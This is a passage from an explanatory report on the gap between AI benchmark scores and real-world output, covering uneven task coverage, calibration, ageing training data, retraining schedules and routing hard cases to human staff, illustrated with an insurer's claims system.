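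The same reasoning applies to tasks. The probability that a randomly chosen task falls in a given span is proportional to the span's length, so the average length of the span around a task is E[X²] / E[X], where X is the length of a span and E means the average over spans. With randomly scattered knowledge points, E[X] is 1/λ and E[X²] is 2/λ², which gives 2/λ. More intuitively, the nearest knowledge point to the left of a random task is 1/λ away on average, and so is the nearest one to the right, so the span between them averages 2/λ.

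The average error within a span is a sixth of its length, so the average error that users experience is

(2/λ) / 6 = 1/(3λ).

A calculation based on the average span would give 1/(6λ), which is only half as much.

### When a blind user should adopt the tool

In the model, using the tool on a task yields a payoff of 1 − σ²/q, where σ² is the tool's squared error. A perfect answer is worth 1, and doing without the tool is worth zero. The tolerance for error, q, is the squared error at which using the tool is no better than doing without it. This tolerance is higher when mistakes do less harm or are easier to catch.

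A *blind* user cannot see σ² for a particular task and has to use the tool for every task or for none. The average payoff from using it is 1 − 1/(3λq), so a blind user should adopt the tool only if

q ≥ 1/(3λ).

A firm that relies on a test giving every span equal weight would adopt the tool whenever q is at least 1/(6λ). Suppose there is one knowledge point per unit of distance (λ = 1) and the firm's tolerance, q, is 0.25. The average error on the test is 0.17, so the firm expects to gain 0.33 per task. The average error on the tasks its staff delegate is 0.33, so the firm actually loses 0.33 per task. Staff may keep using the tool anyway, because delegating saves them effort while the firm bears the losses from errors.

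### More coverage and more even coverage

Gans models scaling, the use of more data and computing power, as an increase in λ. New knowledge points can only shorten the span around a task, so the expected error falls or stays the same everywhere. Doubling λ halves the average error.

But the spans remain just as uneven relative to one another. On the bridge, doubling the density of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and 80% of the walker's distance is still on the longer ones. With randomly scattered points, users experience twice the error implied by the average span, however many points there are. Gans suggests this helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

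Making the spans more even would reduce the penalty. In general, the experienced error is

(1 + CV²) / (6λ),

where CV is the standard deviation of the span lengths divided by their mean. CV is 1 for randomly scattered points and 0 for evenly spaced ones, which remove the penalty altogether.

A developer therefore gains most by splitting the longest spans. If a 10-metre stretch of the bridge has an 8-metre span and a 2-metre span, adding a pylon in the middle of the longer one lowers the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while adding it in the middle of the shorter one lowers the average only to 6.6. The average span is 3.3 metres either way, so a test that weights spans equally would give both choices the same score.

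Evenness matters more still if large errors do disproportionate harm. Gans adds a penalty that rises with the square of σ² and shows that high-stakes users may then prefer a tool with a worse average but fewer extreme errors. Firms with different stakes could therefore reasonably choose different tools after reading the same test results.

### What visible reliability is worth

Now suppose users can see σ² before deciding whether to rely on the tool for a task. This is perfect calibration. Such an *informed* user relies on the tool only when σ² is at most q, so the payoff on a task is never negative.

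The value of being informed depends only on R = 3λq, which equals 1 at the blind user's threshold. Compared with using the tool on everything, seeing its reliability adds

(2/9) × e^(−2R/3) × [R × K₀(2R/3) + (3 − R) × K₁(2R/3)],

where K₀ and K₁ are standard mathematical functions (modified Bessel functions). When R is 1, K₀(2/3) is about 0.697 and K₁(2/3) about 1.126, so the formula gives

0.222 × 0.513 × (0.697 + 2 × 1.126) = 0.336.

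Blind use is worth nothing at this point, while informed use is worth about 0.34, or a third of the value of a tool that never made mistakes. The informed user relies on the tool for 61% of tasks. A blind user gains the same amount on those tasks but loses all of it on the other 39%.

Applying Gans's formulas to other values of R gives the following results.

| R | Value to a blind user | Value to an informed user | Share of tasks an informed user gives to the tool |
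|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (does not adopt) | 0.18 | 35% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |

When coverage doubles from R = 0.5 to R = 1, the informed user gains 0.16 and the blind user gains nothing. When it doubles again to R = 2, the blind user gains 0.50, but the informed user gains only 0.22 because they were already avoiding the worst tasks. Visible reliability is therefore most useful for a tool that is not yet good enough to use blindly, and it adds only 0.05 at R = 2.

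These figures are upper limits, because no real tool shows its exact expected error. A noisy confidence score would be worth less, and a firm that used one to send doubtful cases to staff would also have to pay for their time.

Gans also considers a slower "reasoning" mode that costs extra on each task. He treats it as a second, independent estimate with error variance v, which reduces the error from σ² to σ²v / (σ² + v). If v is 1, reasoning cuts an error of 2 to 0.67, but an error of 0.25 only to 0.20. An informed user would therefore pay for reasoning only on the harder tasks.

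### Learning where the tool works

Users who can't see a tool's reliability can try to learn it from experience. In Gans's model of this process, a user checks the tool on one task at a time, always choosing the task whose reliability is most uncertain. Each check also provides information about similar tasks. After an initial period, the uncertainty that remains about the least-known task is at most about

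4 × (noise in each check) × γ / t,

where t is the number of checks and γ is the most information that t checks could provide about the tool's reliability across all tasks.

In a narrow workflow with stable templates, γ grows slowly and the uncertainty shrinks quickly. When tasks differ in many ways, the uncertainty shrinks much more slowly. Under one standard description of a rough reliability map, halving the limit takes about four times as many checks if tasks vary along one dimension, but about 2,000 times as many if they vary along ten.

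Gans calls this a "speed limit on mastery", but the result sets an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, so it guarantees a minimum speed of learning, not a maximum. Users with good intuitions about what makes tasks similar might learn much faster.

They might also learn more slowly, since few people deliberately test a tool where a failure would be expensive. Suppose the insurer's staff stop using the system for barn claims after some bad decisions. If a new version handles those claims well, they may never find out. Gans calls this an *abstention trap*, and shows that an improvement far from the tasks a user tries may never affect that user's output. An improvement close to those tasks is more useful, because success there makes the user more confident about neighbouring tasks. Realised output can therefore lag behind a tool's abilities as well as fall short of its test score.

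*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) includes a similar restriction in a model where people's own skills also change. Users in the model get feedback only on the tasks they delegate, and rely on a belief about the tool's average loss for the rest. Their skill grows when they work independently and decays when they delegate. People who delegate too much could therefore find it harder to take the work back after they discover the tool's weaknesses.

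### How far to trust the factor of two

The factor of two depends on the test giving every span equal weight. If the test instead draws tasks at random from those users bring, the measured and experienced errors are both 1/(3λ), and the paradox causes no deployment gap. In machine learning terms, Gans describes a covariate shift, since only the mix of tasks differs between the test and use.

Gans argues that many benchmarks come close to weighting spans equally because they average scores across subjects or types of task. The resemblance is loose, since a subject such as law presumably contains both long and short spans, and test designers can't weight spans equally when nobody can see where they begin and end. Some benchmarks even lean the other way, towards unusual or difficult tasks. Many of BIG-bench's 204 tasks are unusual by design, and OWE-Bench includes only tasks that leading agents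 found difficult.

The model also assumes that users' tasks fall evenly along the line. Developers may have more data on popular tasks, in which case users' tasks would fall in short spans more often than the model predicts. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a retitled version of the paper, states more generally that the loss in use exceeds the loss on a benchmark exactly when the system performs worst on the tasks an organisation uses it for most.

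Suppose a tool scores 95% on letters and 70% on contracts, and a benchmark reports the simple average of 82.5%. The tool would average 90% at a firm whose work is 80% letters and 20% contracts, but only 75% at a firm with the opposite mix. Gans recommends that providers publish scores by category so that organisations can make this calculation. The calculation works only if the categories are narrow enough that a firm's own contracts resemble the ones in the test.

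Even with a test that weights spans equally, the factor could be smaller than two if developers had filled the worst gaps, or many times larger if a few spans were extremely long. Gans does not use data to estimate how even or dense coverage is, or how much error anyone tolerates, so a firm can't use the model to calculate its own threshold. Real tasks also differ along many dimensions. Users are still more likely to land in large gaps than in small ones, but Gans notes that the exact factor may not hold. The model also assumes that the right answers never change, so it can't show a tool's knowledge going out of date.

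Researchers could test the prediction that scaling leaves relative unevenness unchanged. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index of jaggedness. For each task, they measure how many human standard deviations a model scores above or below the human average, then take the standard deviation of those scores across tasks. In an illustration with two tests, competition mathematics and visual puzzles, the index fell from 1.50 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro.

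The index measures absolute unevenness, which also shrinks in Gans's model as coverage grows, so this fall is consistent with his model. Two tests are too few to show a trend. The older model had already answered about 13 of the 15 mathematics problems correctly, so most of the room for improvement was in the visual puzzles.

Thin coverage may not be the whole explanation. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small neural networks on an artificial game in which the right prediction for every position is known. The networks had to add up numbers, sort the total into one of three categories and combine the result with earlier events. Their average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences their predicted probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points.

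The networks' misclassifications clustered near the cutoffs between categories, where a small change in the total changes the right answer. That fits Gans's picture of a rough path between known points. But some failures remained even when Tsiokos gave the networks the exact totals, so better knowledge of the underlying quantities did not solve the whole problem. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) offers a different theory, that unevenness depends on which abilities training adjusts most. The paper leaves that theory for others to test. If the theory is right, a developer might be able to make a tool perform more evenly without making it larger.

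### Can users tell where a tool works?

The best-known experiment on this question predates Gans's model and was one of its motivations. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), whose results first circulated in 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave realistic work to 758 people at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. One group had no AI, another had OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

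On 18 tasks the researchers judged to be within GPT-4's abilities, such as developing and marketing a new product, people with AI completed 12.2% more of them, worked 25.1% faster, and received higher ratings from graders. The researchers then set a problem they had chosen to be beyond GPT-4. It asked for a recommendation on brand strategy, and the right answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes.

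According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), 84.5% of the consultants without AI got this problem right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed an important point in the interviews, and many consultants followed it to the wrong conclusion. The introduction to prompting may have made them more confident in the tool without helping them see its limits.

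These consultants were in much the same position as Gans's blind user, even though they were working in their own field. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, notes that those who questioned or amended GPT-4's suggestions did better than those who accepted them passively. But the experiment included only one problem beyond the frontier, which the researchers picked because they expected GPT-4 to fail. The results show how much harm misplaced trust can do on such a task, but the experiment didn't measure how often consultants would face one.

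GPT-4 is long out of date, and current tools might well solve the brand problem, but AI performance is still uneven. The July 2026 review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that AI has passed documented expert baselines on many well-specified tasks, while people are still measurably better in areas such as calibration and reliability over long pieces of work.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, found that where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. They collected 19,000 examples of people judging how likely a model was to answer a question correctly after seeing it succeed or fail on another. These judgements followed consistent patterns but did not always match the models' abilities.

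In Gans's basic model, extra coverage never makes anyone worse off. His blind users know the tool's average error, and his informed users know its error on every task. But the people Vafa and colleagues studied were partly wrong about where the tool worked, and an impressive answer could lead them to trust it on a task where it would fail. The value of visible reliability in Gans's model, 0.34 at the threshold, therefore cannot be used to estimate what users gain from their own impressions.

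More recent evidence suggests that people respond to how often a tool fails, but less clearly to which tasks it fails on. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it themselves and earn 50 cents for each success.

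Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more, since such failures are surprising.

The bids also fell less than the tool's record would justify. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate and cared only about average winnings would bid up to 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. That is a drop of 20 cents, while the actual drop was 6. The comparison is rough because winning also depended on the participant's own prompt.

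Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reactions to uneven tools depend on whether the failures match their expectations and how certain they are about where the failures occur. A calculator has very different abilities from a person, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do. They could come to rely on an AI tool in the same way if its failures followed a pattern they could learn. This is most likely in repetitive work, since Kelly and colleagues found that the best models' mistakes tend to recur on the same few questions.

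## What happens to output when the world changes after training?

In Gans's model, a tool's knowledge never goes out of date, but in real use it often does. The insurer's system lost 1.5 points of accuracy when the policy terms changed, although the system itself hadn't. Economists can treat this kind of loss as depreciation, like the value a machine or building loses each year. Data lose value when they no longer match the world, rather than through use, so their rate of depreciation depends on how fast the world changes.

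### Forecasting a moving target

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, build a model of a whole economy around this idea. Each firm chooses a production technique, which could stand for how much stock to order or which customers to target. The best technique, θ (theta), drifts over time:

θₜ₊₁ = m + ρ(θₜ − m) + shock.

Here m is the long-run average of θ, ρ (rho) is the share of any departure from m that carries over to the next period, and the shock has variance σ². Firms can't observe θ directly, so they estimate it from data that their own sales generate. The quality of a firm's product falls with the squared distance between the technique it chose and the best one.

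The firm's *stock of knowledge*, Ω (omega), is 1 divided by the expected squared error of its forecast of θ. An expected squared error of 0.01 therefore means a stock of 100. If firms don't trade data, the stock changes as follows:

Ωₜ₊₁ = 1 / (ρ²/Ωₜ + σ²) + precision of new data.

The first term is the old knowledge that is still useful. The old forecast error carries over, multiplied by ρ², and the new shock adds σ² to it. The share of knowledge lost in one period is

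1 − 1 / (ρ² + σ²Ω).

This share is higher when θ is more volatile and when the firm knows more to begin with. The table shows a firm that collects no new data for one period. It uses Farboodi and Veldkamp's estimates from US productivity data, ρ = 0.98 and σ² = 0.0026, and their fitted formula for product quality, 1.18 − 1.90/Ω (leaving out errors that no data could prevent).

| Starting stock | Stock one period later | Knowledge lost | Fall in quality |
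|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82 | 18% | 0.4% |
| 400 | 200 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 100, with σ² doubled | 68 | 32% | 0.8% |

The better-informed firm loses half its knowledge because the same shock is large compared with its small forecast error. To stay at 400, it needs new data that adds 200 every period, while the other firm needs only 18 to stay at 100. Even a firm that knew θ perfectly would start the next period with a stock of at most 1/σ², or about 385, before adding new data.

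Yet quality falls by about the same amount in the first two rows, with the expected squared error rising by 0.0022 in one and 0.0025 in the other. Output depends on this error, so a high rate of depreciation does not imply an equally large loss of output.

Estimates for individual companies also suggest that knowledge goes out of date quickly and that data raise profit only modestly. Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026), in *The Missing Value of Data*, apply the same formula to US public companies, using errors in their revenue forecasts to infer how much they know. Their estimates imply that about 76% of the median firm's knowledge goes out of date within a year. The firm's private data reduce its squared forecast error by 71% but raise its gross profit by only about 1.4%. In 2020, when many banks' models also performed worse, firms gained almost no useful new data.

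These figures are averages for whole companies, and most of those companies' profit does not depend on a single forecast. A business such as Zillow Offers, which bet $400,000 on each price forecast, can lose far more from outdated data.

### How fast text goes out of date

Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, measured how a language model's training data loses value over time. They split posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit, written between 2006 and 2018, by date and trained small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to predict the next word. They then tested each model on text from other periods and calculated how much text from the test period would have produced an equally good model.

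Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) found in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* that after about seven years, 100 MB of text was only as useful as 50 MB of current text. They repeated the analysis for separate Reddit forums and found that the rate at which text lost its value varied widely by subject.

| Forum | Years for 100 MB to lose half its value |
|---|---|
| History | more than 100 |
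| Movies | 26.5 |
| Technology | 12.8 |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 |
| Politics | 4.6 |
| World news | 3.0 |
| Hockey | 2.8 |

The figure for history is an extrapolation, because the data cover only about 12 years. A smooth rate can also hide sudden changes. Political text from October 2012 lost most of its value in 2015, as the US presidential campaign began. A firm that had measured the decline until 2014 would have expected a much slower loss.

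A system can lose much less than half its performance when its data lose half their value. In the formula that Svanberg and colleagues used for vision systems, halving the amount of data raises the error rate by about 9%. If the insurer's system followed that formula, its error rate would rise from 5.8% to 6.3%. At $50 per error, its output would fall from $6,520 to about $6,220 per thousand claims, or by 5%. This estimate is rough because it treats old data as equivalent to a smaller amount of data, when old data can also be wrong.

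### Why a fixed discount rate fails

Valavi and colleagues prove that when the distribution has changed, a firm cannot make up for the age of its data by collecting more old data. A model trained on unlimited old data learns the old distribution perfectly, and a limited amount of current data is enough to match that model's performance. This differs from depreciation at a fixed yearly rate, which a firm could offset with more data.

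Suppose the insurer wants to estimate the share of hail claims that need an inspection. The share was 30% in its old files and is now 40%. With n old files, the expected squared error of the estimate is 0.21/n + 0.01. The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the squared difference between the old and new shares, which doesn't shrink. With n new files, the expected squared error is 0.24/n.

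| Old files | Expected squared error | New files that do as well | Value of an old file, relative to a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.031 | 8 | 77% |
| 100 | 0.012 | 20 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 24 | 0.2% |

No single discount rate fits all three rows, even though the files are equally old. The ageing rates for Reddit text therefore apply only to collections of about 100 MB, and a larger collection would lose a greater share of its value. Farboodi and Veldkamp's depreciation rate also rises the more a firm knows. In their calibration, replacing that rate with the fixed 6.6% a year from accounting rules understates the value of data by about half.

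Adding old data can make a model worse, but it helps when new data are scarce. With 50 new hail files, the insurer's expected squared error is 0.0048. Adding 100 old files and weighting all 150 equally raises the error to 0.0059, because the old files pull the estimate towards 30%. With only 10 new files, adding the 100 old ones reduces the error from 0.024 to 0.010.

For this reason, Valavi and colleagues recommend that small firms build up a stock of data and that growing firms rely more on the flow of new data and delete some of their old data. Giving old data less weight would be better than deleting them, but the best weights change as the collection grows, and recalculating them takes a lot of computation. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, old data never do harm, because firms know how fast θ drifts, which real firms rarely do, and weight their data perfectly.

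### Language models on newer events, code and documents

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its *cutoff*. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on old Polish texts, summarises earlier evidence on how models perform on later text. In 2021 Lazaridou and colleagues found that larger models also got worse on text from after their cutoff. In 2022 Luu and colleagues found across eight tasks that further training on newer text recovered only part of the lost performance.

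In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) tested eight models on 31,510 questions about news events from 2020 to 2024. Average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 4.2% a year before its training-data cutoff in April 2023 and by 18.5% a year after it.

This drop has other causes besides ageing. A model can remember an event from before its cutoff but has to predict a later one, which is harder even for a well-informed person. Some models also refused to answer more and more often, and the researchers counted refusals as errors, although a refusal usually costs a business less than a confident mistake.

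Whether accuracy falls after a model's training cutoff also depends on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions about scientific papers published over 26 months. Accuracy did not fall after the cutoff when a language model wrote the questions, but it did when the researchers removed words from the same papers and asked the models to fill them in. In an existing set of programming problems, scores were also lower on problems published after a model's cutoff, but this decline disappeared when a language model reworded the problems without changing their solutions.

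Models most likely scored lower on newer problems because they had memorised some of the older ones in their original wording. If so, the lower scores aren't evidence that their programming skill had gone out of date. Models could still do worse on new code for other reasons, for example when a software library changes its commands.

Outdated answers are a clearer problem when the facts change. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal questions, describes a test of eight models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed with new evidence. Performance fell sharply, and the models often gave the old answer because most of the literature in their training data predated the change. The insurer's pooled hail files have the same problem, since a few new cases can't outweigh many old ones. The paper also cites experiments in which newer models were more capable, but their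 performance on questions about the future often declined faster. Farboodi and Veldkamp's formula would predict a faster decline for models that know more, though the pattern could have other causes.

A firm may not know how old a model's knowledge is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated cutoffs by asking models about dated events, and found that some differed from the developers' stated dates by months or years. One model can have several partial cutoffs, because different stages of training add different knowledge. Smaller models were less likely to decline questions about events after their cutoff, and so more likely to invent an answer.

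### What retrieval and further training recover

With *retrieval*, software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant ones along with the question. Dai and colleagues gave models five news articles per question, all published before the day of the event. Recent articles generally improved accuracy, but accuracy still declined over time. One small model sometimes did worse with articles from before its own training cutoff than with no articles.

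When models were given the article that contained the answer, their accuracy approached 90%, although most still did slightly worse on later articles. A firm that has changed its rules can often supply the answer too, because the new rule is already written down. Retrieval can then recover most of the lost accuracy if it finds the right document and the firm has removed the old version. It helps less when nobody has written the answer down, as with next month's house prices.

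All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment used a simple keyword search. Current AI agents can search repeatedly and check what they find, so they probably recover more.

Further training on recent text has produced smaller gains. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updated six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on questions about events after the last update. Five improved. The average gain was 0.028 on a score from 0 to 1, and the largest was 0.059. The training text couldn't contain the answers, so more recent background knowledge probably helped the models guess better.

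### A model in which data never age

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, assume that data never lose value. They argue that a task, once defined, stays the same, so a system that has learned it can always do it. The assumption is reasonable for reading a printed number on a form, but much less so for pricing a house.

In their model, either workers or AI systems (which count as capital) can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Every task produces data as it is done, and the productivity of AI on that task is

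productivity = f × D^η.

D is the amount of useful data, f is how readily the task benefits from data, and η (eta) is between 0 and 1, so each addition to the data helps less than the last. If η is 0.5, quadrupling the data doubles productivity. D can include data from related tasks, because data can *spill over* between tasks. For example, records of one kind of legal work may improve a system's performance on another.

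The formula comes from a scaling law like the one that Li and colleagues fitted for image recognition. For language models, the loss is roughly

1/N^α + 1/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and α and β are positive constants. If the model is very large, the first term almost disappears and only the shortage of data matters. Farboodi and colleagues then assume that productivity is 1 divided by the loss, perhaps raised to some power. They call this a "substantial" assumption.

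One way to map performance to output is to assume that output varies inversely with loss. In the simplest case, a system with 25% more loss in use than in testing would produce 20% less than expected (1/1.25 = 0.8). Under this assumption, enough data could raise productivity without limit. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, by contrast, some shocks are unpredictable, so even perfect data can't raise quality above a maximum.

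#### Why the last tasks take so long

AI eventually takes over all tasks if the elasticity of substitution between them is at most 1/η. If tasks are easier to substitute than that, firms may keep putting capital into the tasks that already have plenty of data, and the others may stay with workers. Strong enough links between tasks prevent workers from keeping those tasks, because data from automated tasks eventually improve AI on the rest.

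Full automation is slow to finish, even when it is certain. With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. For example, if the share were inversely proportional to time and people did 10% of tasks after 10 years, they would do 5% after 20 years and 2.5% after 40, so each halving would take twice as long as the one before. AI may be able to do the remaining tasks, but paying people to do them remains cheaper because computing power is more valuable on tasks where AI is already very productive.

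#### What would change if data aged

Suppose the data on each task lost a fixed share δ (delta) of their value every year. Despite the objections above to fixed rates, one is enough to show the effect. If a task produced y new cases a year, its stock of useful data would level off at y/δ. With 1,000 new cases a year, that would be 20,000 cases if data lost 5% of their value a year, and 4,000 if they lost 25%. With η at 0.5, AI would be about 2.2 times as productive at the 5% rate as at the 25% rate.

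If data lost value with age and capital were fixed, the productivity of AI on each task would stop rising. Some tasks could then stay with people permanently, most likely those that are rare or change quickly. Spillovers from related tasks would help only if those tasks produced data that were still current. Ageing would also weaken the model's prediction that growth becomes explosive within a finite time when firms can accumulate capital. Farboodi and colleagues list the absence of data depreciation among the reasons for that result.

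### When to retrain

A firm whose system is losing accuracy must either pay for an update or accept the loss for longer. Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, compare three options. The firm can retain the model, recalibrate its predictions using a small sample of new cases, or refit it on a full set of new data. Recalibration is cheap, but its benefit is uncertain because the firm doesn't know how much the world has changed. A refit removes most of that uncertainty but can cost tens of thousands of dollars or more.

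They borrow a formula from investment theory to score each option:

score = −E − (λ/2) × V₁ − (θ/2) × V₂.

E is the expected squared error, V₁ is the variance from random sampling, and V₂ is the variance from uncertainty about how much the model has decayed. The weights λ and θ describe how much the user dislikes each kind of uncertainty (θ here is unrelated to the best technique above). Hoffman and colleagues designed the method for researchers who use predictions in statistical studies. A firm would need to replace the squared error with lost output.

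If the firm knows the rate of decline, it can use a simpler calculation. Suppose a refit costs the insurer $60,000, including labels for new claims, and restores full accuracy. Accuracy then falls by 0.2 points a month. The insurer handles 10,000 claims a month, and at $50 per error each point of accuracy is worth $6,000 a month. Every month of delay therefore adds $1,200 to the monthly loss. If the insurer refits every T months, its average monthly cost is

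60,000/T + 1,200 × T/2.

| Months between refits | Refits, per month | Lost output, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $30,000 | $1,200 | $31,200 |
| 6 | $10,000 | $3,600 | $13,600 |
| 10 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| 12 | $5,000 | $7,200 | $12,200 |
| 24 | $2,500 | $14,400 | $16,900 |

The cheapest refitting interval is √(2 × 60,000/1,200), or 10 months. Refitting every two months, as Li and colleagues assumed for vision systems, would cost more than twice as much. The interval depends on how accuracy affects output as well as on how fast accuracy declines. If the insurer handled four times as many claims, it should refit every five months. If instead errors were harmless and a point of accuracy were worth only $1,000 a month, it should wait about two years.

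Misjudging a steady decline adds relatively little to the insurer's costs. If it refitted every 20 months instead of every 10, its total cost would rise by only 25%, to $15,000 a month. A sudden change is more expensive. The new policy terms lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, which would cost $9,000 a month at this volume. If they took effect just after a refit, waiting ten months for the next one would cost $90,000, so the insurer should refit as soon as it has enough claims decided under the new terms.

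## How much output can checking and handing over hard cases recover?

A firm that cannot yet update its system can have people check the system's answers or handle the cases it is likely to get wrong. How much output this recovers depends on how well the firm can identify those cases and how much staff time they take.

### Dividing claims between the system and staff

In the earlier calculations, the $10 gain from each correct decision was the staff time it saved. To compare the system with staff, suppose instead that a correct decision is worth $10 whoever makes it, a wrong one still costs $50, and staff time costs $5 per claim. Suppose also that staff make no errors, so each claim they decide yields a net $5, and that running the system and detecting novel claims cost nothing.

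The system then makes $7.60 on the average familiar claim, where it is 96% accurate, and loses $14 on the average novel one, where it is 60% accurate.

| Who decides | Share decided by staff | Net value per 1,000 claims | Share of the $10,000 maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone, test mix | 0% | $6,520 | 0.652 |
| System alone, mix in use | 0% | $2,200 | 0.22 |
| Staff alone, either mix | 100% | $5,000 | 0.5 |
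| Staff take every novel claim, mix in use | 25% | $6,950 | 0.695 |
| Staff take 80% of novel claims and 10% of familiar ones, mix in use | 27.5% | $5,805 | 0.58 |

The system does better than staff on the test mix but worse in use. Dividing the claims between them beats using either alone, even with an imperfect detector. With that detector, the insurer would make about $7,030 per thousand claims on the test mix, so the shift to the new mix costs it about $1,230, compared with $4,320 if the system handles every claim.

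The insurer gains $19 by handing a novel claim to staff and loses $2.60 by handing over a familiar one, so it should accept up to seven needless handovers to catch one more novel claim. If it sends 10% of familiar claims to staff, it has to catch at least 63% of the novel ones, or it would do better to leave everything to staff.

The result depends on the cost of detection and the accuracy of staff. If detection cost $1 per claim, the imperfect detector would yield $4,805, less than staff alone. If staff decided only 90% of novel claims correctly, they would lose an average of $1 on each, and even perfect detection would yield $5,450. For this reason, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that good automation requires estimating both the algorithm's and the person's error on each case.

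Detecting novel claims does not help with concept shift. When the insurer's new policy terms lowered accuracy on familiar claims to 94%, those claims looked the same as before, so a detector of novel claims would leave them with the system. The value with perfect detection would fall from $6,950 to $6,050.

### Using the system's confidence

One way to choose which cases to hand over is *selective prediction*, in which a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Machine-learning researchers call the share of cases it answers "coverage", which is different from the coverage of tasks in Gans's model. With a higher threshold, the system answers fewer cases but should make fewer errors on those it answers.

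The best threshold depends on what happens to a claim if the system doesn't decide it. If the system is right with probability p, its decision is worth $10p − $50(1 − p) on average. This exceeds the $5 from handing the claim to staff only if p is above 91.7%. If there were no staff to take the claim, the threshold would be the earlier break-even level of 83.3%.

This rule works only if the system's confidence is calibrated on the cases it processes in use. Suppose the system reported 95% confidence on half of the novel claims, although it was right on only 60% of them. If staff received the other half and still received 10% of the familiar claims, the insurer would make $4,380 per thousand claims, less than it would make with staff alone.

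Confidence scores come from the same training as the answers, so they can fail on the same unfamiliar cases. The eye-disease models' calibration on familiar cameras poorly predicted their calibration on a new one, and the sepsis alert thresholds did not transfer from one hospital to another.

Language models can be overconfident too, as Cole and colleagues found when models forecast their own scores on engineering tasks. Those forecasts were for whole tasks, so they don't show how well a model can identify the individual cases it will get wrong. An overconfident model could still help identify those cases if it were less confident about them than about the rest. The insurer could then raise the threshold, but it would need labelled claims from the new region to know how far.

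Another method is to ask a model the same question several times and send the case to a person if the answers differ. This would miss any error that the model repeats. The models that Kelly and colleagues tested often failed the same question on every try, although their wrong answers may not always have matched.

A firm may also know little about how good its detector is. With only 50 novel claims in the insurer's test, a detector with a measured catch rate of 80% could plausibly have a true rate from 69% to 91%. The insurer's forecast would then range from about $5,280 to $6,330 per thousand claims, even if the detector worked equally well in the new region.

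### When experts run out of time

Economists studied how firms hand over hard cases long before language models existed. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, considers a firm in which it is costly to match each problem with someone who can solve it. Production workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists.

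Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to this kind of model. A worker, human or AI, can solve a share z of problems alone. Each request for help takes an amount of an expert's time, h, whether or not the expert knows the answer. The number of workers that one expert can support, n, is given by

h × n × (1 − z) = 1.

The same formula gives the number of claims that an hour of expert time can support. Suppose an expert needs six minutes for each claim the system hands over, so h is 0.1 hours. If the system hands over every novel claim and nothing else, an hour of expert time supports 200 claims on the test mix and 40 on the mix in use. The insurer needs five times as many expert hours for the same number of claims, even though the system's accuracy on the claims it keeps hasn't changed.

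An insurer that based its staffing on the test may not have those hours. With the imperfect detector, it would expect to hand over 135 claims per thousand but would have to hand over 275. If staff could take only 135 of them, chosen at random, and the system decided the rest, the value would fall from $5,805 to about $3,970. A shift can therefore reduce output by causing a shortage of experts, even if the detector works as well as it did in testing. Giving staff the most unusual-looking claims first would recover some of the loss.

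The original model does not include changes in the mix of problems, but a harder mix has the same effect as a fall in z. A harder mix would also reduce the share of problems that experts can solve. Since a request takes experts the same time whether or not they can solve the problem, they would then spend some of their time without producing any output.

Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful and human time is scarce. They find that total output is higher when AI can work independently than when it can only advise people. If the AI is only as capable as the people who previously did routine work, some of those people move to solving exceptions. But the model assumes that a worker always knows when it has failed to solve a problem, and that an unsolved problem produces nothing rather than causing a loss. Independent AI could have a smaller advantage if it made undetected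 errors that cost $50 each.

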